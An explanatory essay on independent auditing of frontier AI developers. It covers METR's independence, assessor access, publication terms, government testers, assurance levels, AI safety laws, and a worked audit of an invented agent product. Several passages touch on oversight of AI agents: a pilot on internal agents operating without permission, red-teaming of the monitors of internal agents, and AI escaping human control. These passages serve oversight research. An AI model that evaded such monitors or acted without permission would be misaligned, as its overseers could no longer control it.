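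METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so donors can evidently support a sizeable assessor. But donors can also stop giving, and they may have interests of their own.

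Critics doubt that refusing fees is enough to make an evaluator independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar financial and personnel links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard, misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

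These ties are a reason to look closely at METR's findings, some of which have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that does AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its size and wording. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured assessor would probably not have published either finding, though a less friendly one might have gone further. Bak-Coleman's complaint about job offers is easy to act on, since a contract can require assessors to disclose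 them.

### What access the assessor gets

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To check an advertised score, the assessor needs the version that customers get and a list of the developer's earlier attempts. To check a claim that a model can't help someone break into a network, the assessor needs a version without safeguards. If a company says that it would notice its own AI agents misbehaving, the assessor needs access to internal models, logs and staff.

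Governments often get versions of AI models without safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested with safeguards off for its December 2026 cyber range result.

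In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. An outsider with only a customer's account could not have answered METR's question. But each extra document an assessor holds increases the damage a leak would do, so an assessor who only has to check a benchmark score should not ask for the training data.

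### When the assessment happens

Testing before release can prevent harm, but it is often rushed, and the developer may change the model afterwards. Testing after release covers the released product and can take as long as necessary, but customers have already relied on the claim by then.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting external testing much earlier, because companies use models internally long before they release them and some of the worst risks may arise during that use. Apollo, a private evaluator, says that testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has therefore begun to move towards embedded evaluation, in which assessors work inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

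Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026 and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. METR's team began in October. Its position is weaker than that of bank supervisors, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't send its supervisors away. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also come to see things as the staff do. Embedding evaluators seems worth these risks to check claims about a company's internal conduct, but it is unnecessary for claims about a product already on sale.

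### Who may publish

METR's engagements in 2026 show how much the terms can vary, even for the same assessor:

| METR's engagement | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Redact private information, or leave without public notice; it could not veto the report | METR published, with some details removed |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misaligned AI, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes to wording and method |
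| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The terms that look worst did little visible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose the veto and report that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to those terms before METR's new arrangement with Anthropic. But readers learn about a veto only if the company doesn't use it. The pilot had the same problem because companies could leave silently, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked its results and left without readers knowing.

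METR acknowledged other limits of the pilot. It contested only redactions it thought fairly important, and it left out some unflattering statements that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said its need for good relations with the companies had affected such choices.

A developer has good reasons to want some control over what a report reveals, since it may contain instructions for an attack, trade secrets or plain mistakes. For the November assessment, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible for a study of how AI speeds up research, but the redactions mean that readers must take much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR did at least publish a table of which important evidence it could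 and could not discuss.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also asks companies to use several evaluators and to let them explain where they disagree. A workable compromise would let the developer remove only the kinds of information agreed in advance, while the evaluator marks each cut and states whether a conclusion depends on it. A regulator or another trusted body could read the full version.

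### What follows from a bad result

The mildest consequence of an unfavorable assessment is that the assessor publishes its findings and embarrasses the developer. A contract can also require the developer to correct its claim, or to delay a release until it has fixed the problem. A regulator may be able to fine the developer.

Attaching stronger consequences to an assessment makes it harder to ignore, but also gives the developer more reason to hide evidence and dispute every doubtful trial. For an ordinary performance claim, replacing the developer's figure with the audited one is usually enough. When the assessment tests whether a model could help attackers, delaying its release may be justified even if the result is uncertain. In either case, the parties should agree on the consequences before the test, when neither knows who will benefit.

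### The main assessors in December 2026

All four assessors in the table work by agreement with the developer, and none of them can block a release.

| Assessor | Who pays | Access and timing | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models before and after release, with safeguards off in its latest cyber tests | Publishes some results itself | Developers have fixed faults before release |
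| CAISI | US government | Models before and after release, often with fewer or no safeguards | Shares findings across government; its May 2026 announcement promises no public reports | Developers may improve their products voluntarily |
| METR | Donors, including the UK institute, and a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026; tests of other companies' models, usually before release | Publishes its conclusions; Anthropic may redact private information | Public criticism |
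| Accenture | Anthropic | Works inside Anthropic, under a plan announced in September 2026 | Anthropic wants its evaluators to share evidence and conclusions | Anthropic decides what to change |

The two government bodies don't depend on developers' fees or on donations, but they still need developers' cooperation. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it has to get along with the companies whose models it tests. A government can also shrink its own assessor, as the cuts to the Pentagon test office show.

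### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much more thorough system. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would examine the whole company, because an audit of one model can be accurate but misleading. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but miss that its engineers use a more powerful model internally with few restrictions.

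The proposal defines four levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth:

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
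| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal documents and staff | Careless practices; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
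| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at level 1. For that review, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, but had to assume many of the answers were given in good faith.

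The audits companies can buy today are reasonably good at catching mistakes but poor at catching lies. At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At level 2, the auditor checks samples but assumes that they are representative and that nobody is deceiving it. Suppose a developer has records of 200 internal tests, five of them doctored, and an auditor examines ten at random. The chance of picking at least one of the five is about 23 per cent. If the developer has instead deleted five embarrassing tests, the auditor cannot find them in the remaining records, however many it reads. It could discover them only through an independent source, such as the log of computing time.

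Financial auditors have struggled with the same limit for decades. They distinguish error (unintentional misstatement) from fraud, but much of the public believes a clean audit rules out both. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap" and want every AI audit to state its level, which should help a little, though I expect many readers to remember only that the company passed.

Accountants also learned about dependence on large clients from Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors missed enormous frauds. Accounting rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. If its clients all paid equal fees, an AI auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10, and there are hardly that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher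 threshold, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of work.

After Enron, the United States created a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the proposal recommends something similar for AI. It also borrows a simpler rule that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, so that companies are no longer safer hiding a record than showing it.

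Several of the 48 co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. This is a reason to treat the cost estimates with some caution, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The co-authors also call the estimates very uncertain.

### What the laws check

Most of the new laws require someone to check whether a model's developer follows safe practices, rather than what the model can do.

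California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an outsider to check the framework. Publication still helps because journalists and rival researchers can compare what a company promised with what it did.

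In July 2026, Illinois adopted much the same rules in SB 315 and added an audit requirement. According to Latham & Watkins, from January 2028 a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law also sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results.

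*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois auditor checks the developer's compliance. Suppose a framework promises ten attempts at each hacking task before every release. The auditor can confirm that the developer made ten attempts and kept the results. But ten attempts can easily miss a rare success, so a developer could comply fully and still underestimate its model's abilities. The developer also hires its own auditor.

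The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows these evaluations to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, so the Commission could test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

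| Law | Does anyone check capability claims? | Does anyone check safety practices? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No outside test required | Mainly through published frameworks and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside test required | Mainly through published frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only indirectly, where the developer's duties include tests | Yes, in a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
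| EU AI Act | The Commission may, where the claim bears on compliance or systemic risk | The Commission may |

None of the four routinely checks ordinary advertising. If a company says its robot packs car parts with 96 per cent success, a buyer who wants an independent figure has to arrange the audit.

### Objections to independent audits

Developers worry most about secrecy. An assessor that works with several developers holds secrets belonging to each of them, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers and limiting who knows what. METR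 (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by code names. These measures can't remove the risk, which is a good argument for giving assessors only as much access as they need to check the claim.

Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. A $1 million level 2 audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois requirement. The same audit could ruin a start-up, so a revenue threshold makes sense. The staff time an audit takes from a developer's safety team may matter more than the fee.

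Independent experts are scarce because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees help with narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests. But a small team can achieve a lot when it has a specific question. In 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

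The most serious objection is that an audit may become a formality. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An official certificate could then make a guess look like a measurement. This is a strong argument against certifying that a company is "safe", but a much weaker one against checking whether a program repairs what its maker says it repairs, because an auditor can define a successful repair and count how many the program makes. For the harder questions, assessors should probably publish their evidence and disagreements rather than a pass or fail.

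Finally, a developer may change the instructions, tools or safeguards around a model several times during a two-month audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Automated tests could run after every change, while auditors review things that change more slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. For this to work, the developer has to report its changes, and a contract should specify which ones it must report.

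### The terms of one audit

Suppose an invented company called Tarn advertises that its AI agent "repairs 90 per cent of server failures without human help". An association of web-hosting firms wants to know whether this is true before its members buy the product. It might agree the following terms with Tarn and an auditor:

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| System | Tarn 3 with its standard software, through accounts that the auditor buys under another name |
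| Order and payment | The association orders the audit and pays a fixed fee from members' subscriptions |
| Auditor | Drawn by lot from qualified firms that have no shares, job offers or other business with Tarn |
| Trials | 400 failures drawn at random from members' records for the past year and recreated on copies of the servers |
| Success | The server runs normally for 24 hours, with no data lost and no help from a person |
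| Denominator | All 400 trials; the auditor reruns a trial only if its own equipment fails |
| Budget | One attempt per failure, with up to two hours and $20 of computing |
| Evidence | A full record of every trial; the auditor reads 60 random successes and every disputed case |
| Earlier tests | Tarn lists all its own tests of this claim, including abandoned ones |
| Timing | The auditor registers the plan before the first trial and reports within eight weeks |
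| Publication | The auditor publishes whatever the result; Tarn has ten days to point out errors and may remove only customers' details and security secrets |
| Consequence | Tarn replaces its figure with the audited one within 14 days |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as Tarn changes the model or its software |

The anonymous accounts prevent Tarn from giving the auditor a better version than its customers get. The random draw also protects Tarn, since the hosting firms might want a low score to help them bargain over the price.

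With 400 trials and a success rate near 90 per cent, the margin of error is about three points. If each failure takes three hours to recreate and check at $150 an hour, the labour costs $180,000 and the computing at most $8,000. An audit with 100 trials would cost about a quarter as much, but its margin would be six points.

Suppose the agent repairs 332 of the 400 servers, or 83 per cent. The true rate is then probably between 79 and 87 per cent, so Tarn's claim of 90 per cent fails. Tarn objects that 24 of the servers had broken hardware, which no software could have repaired. Without those, the score is 332 of 376, or 88 per cent, with a range of about 85 to 92, and the claim could be true.

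The auditor should keep 83 per cent as the main result, because Tarn's advertisement used the words "server failures", all 400 counted under the contract, and a server with a burnt-out disk is still broken. But Tarn's point that its product is meant for software failures is fair, and the auditor can publish the 88 per cent rate for those failures beside the main figure. The auditor should record the cause of every failure before the agent starts work, so that nobody can raise the second figure by reclassifying software failures the agent didn't fix as hardware problems.
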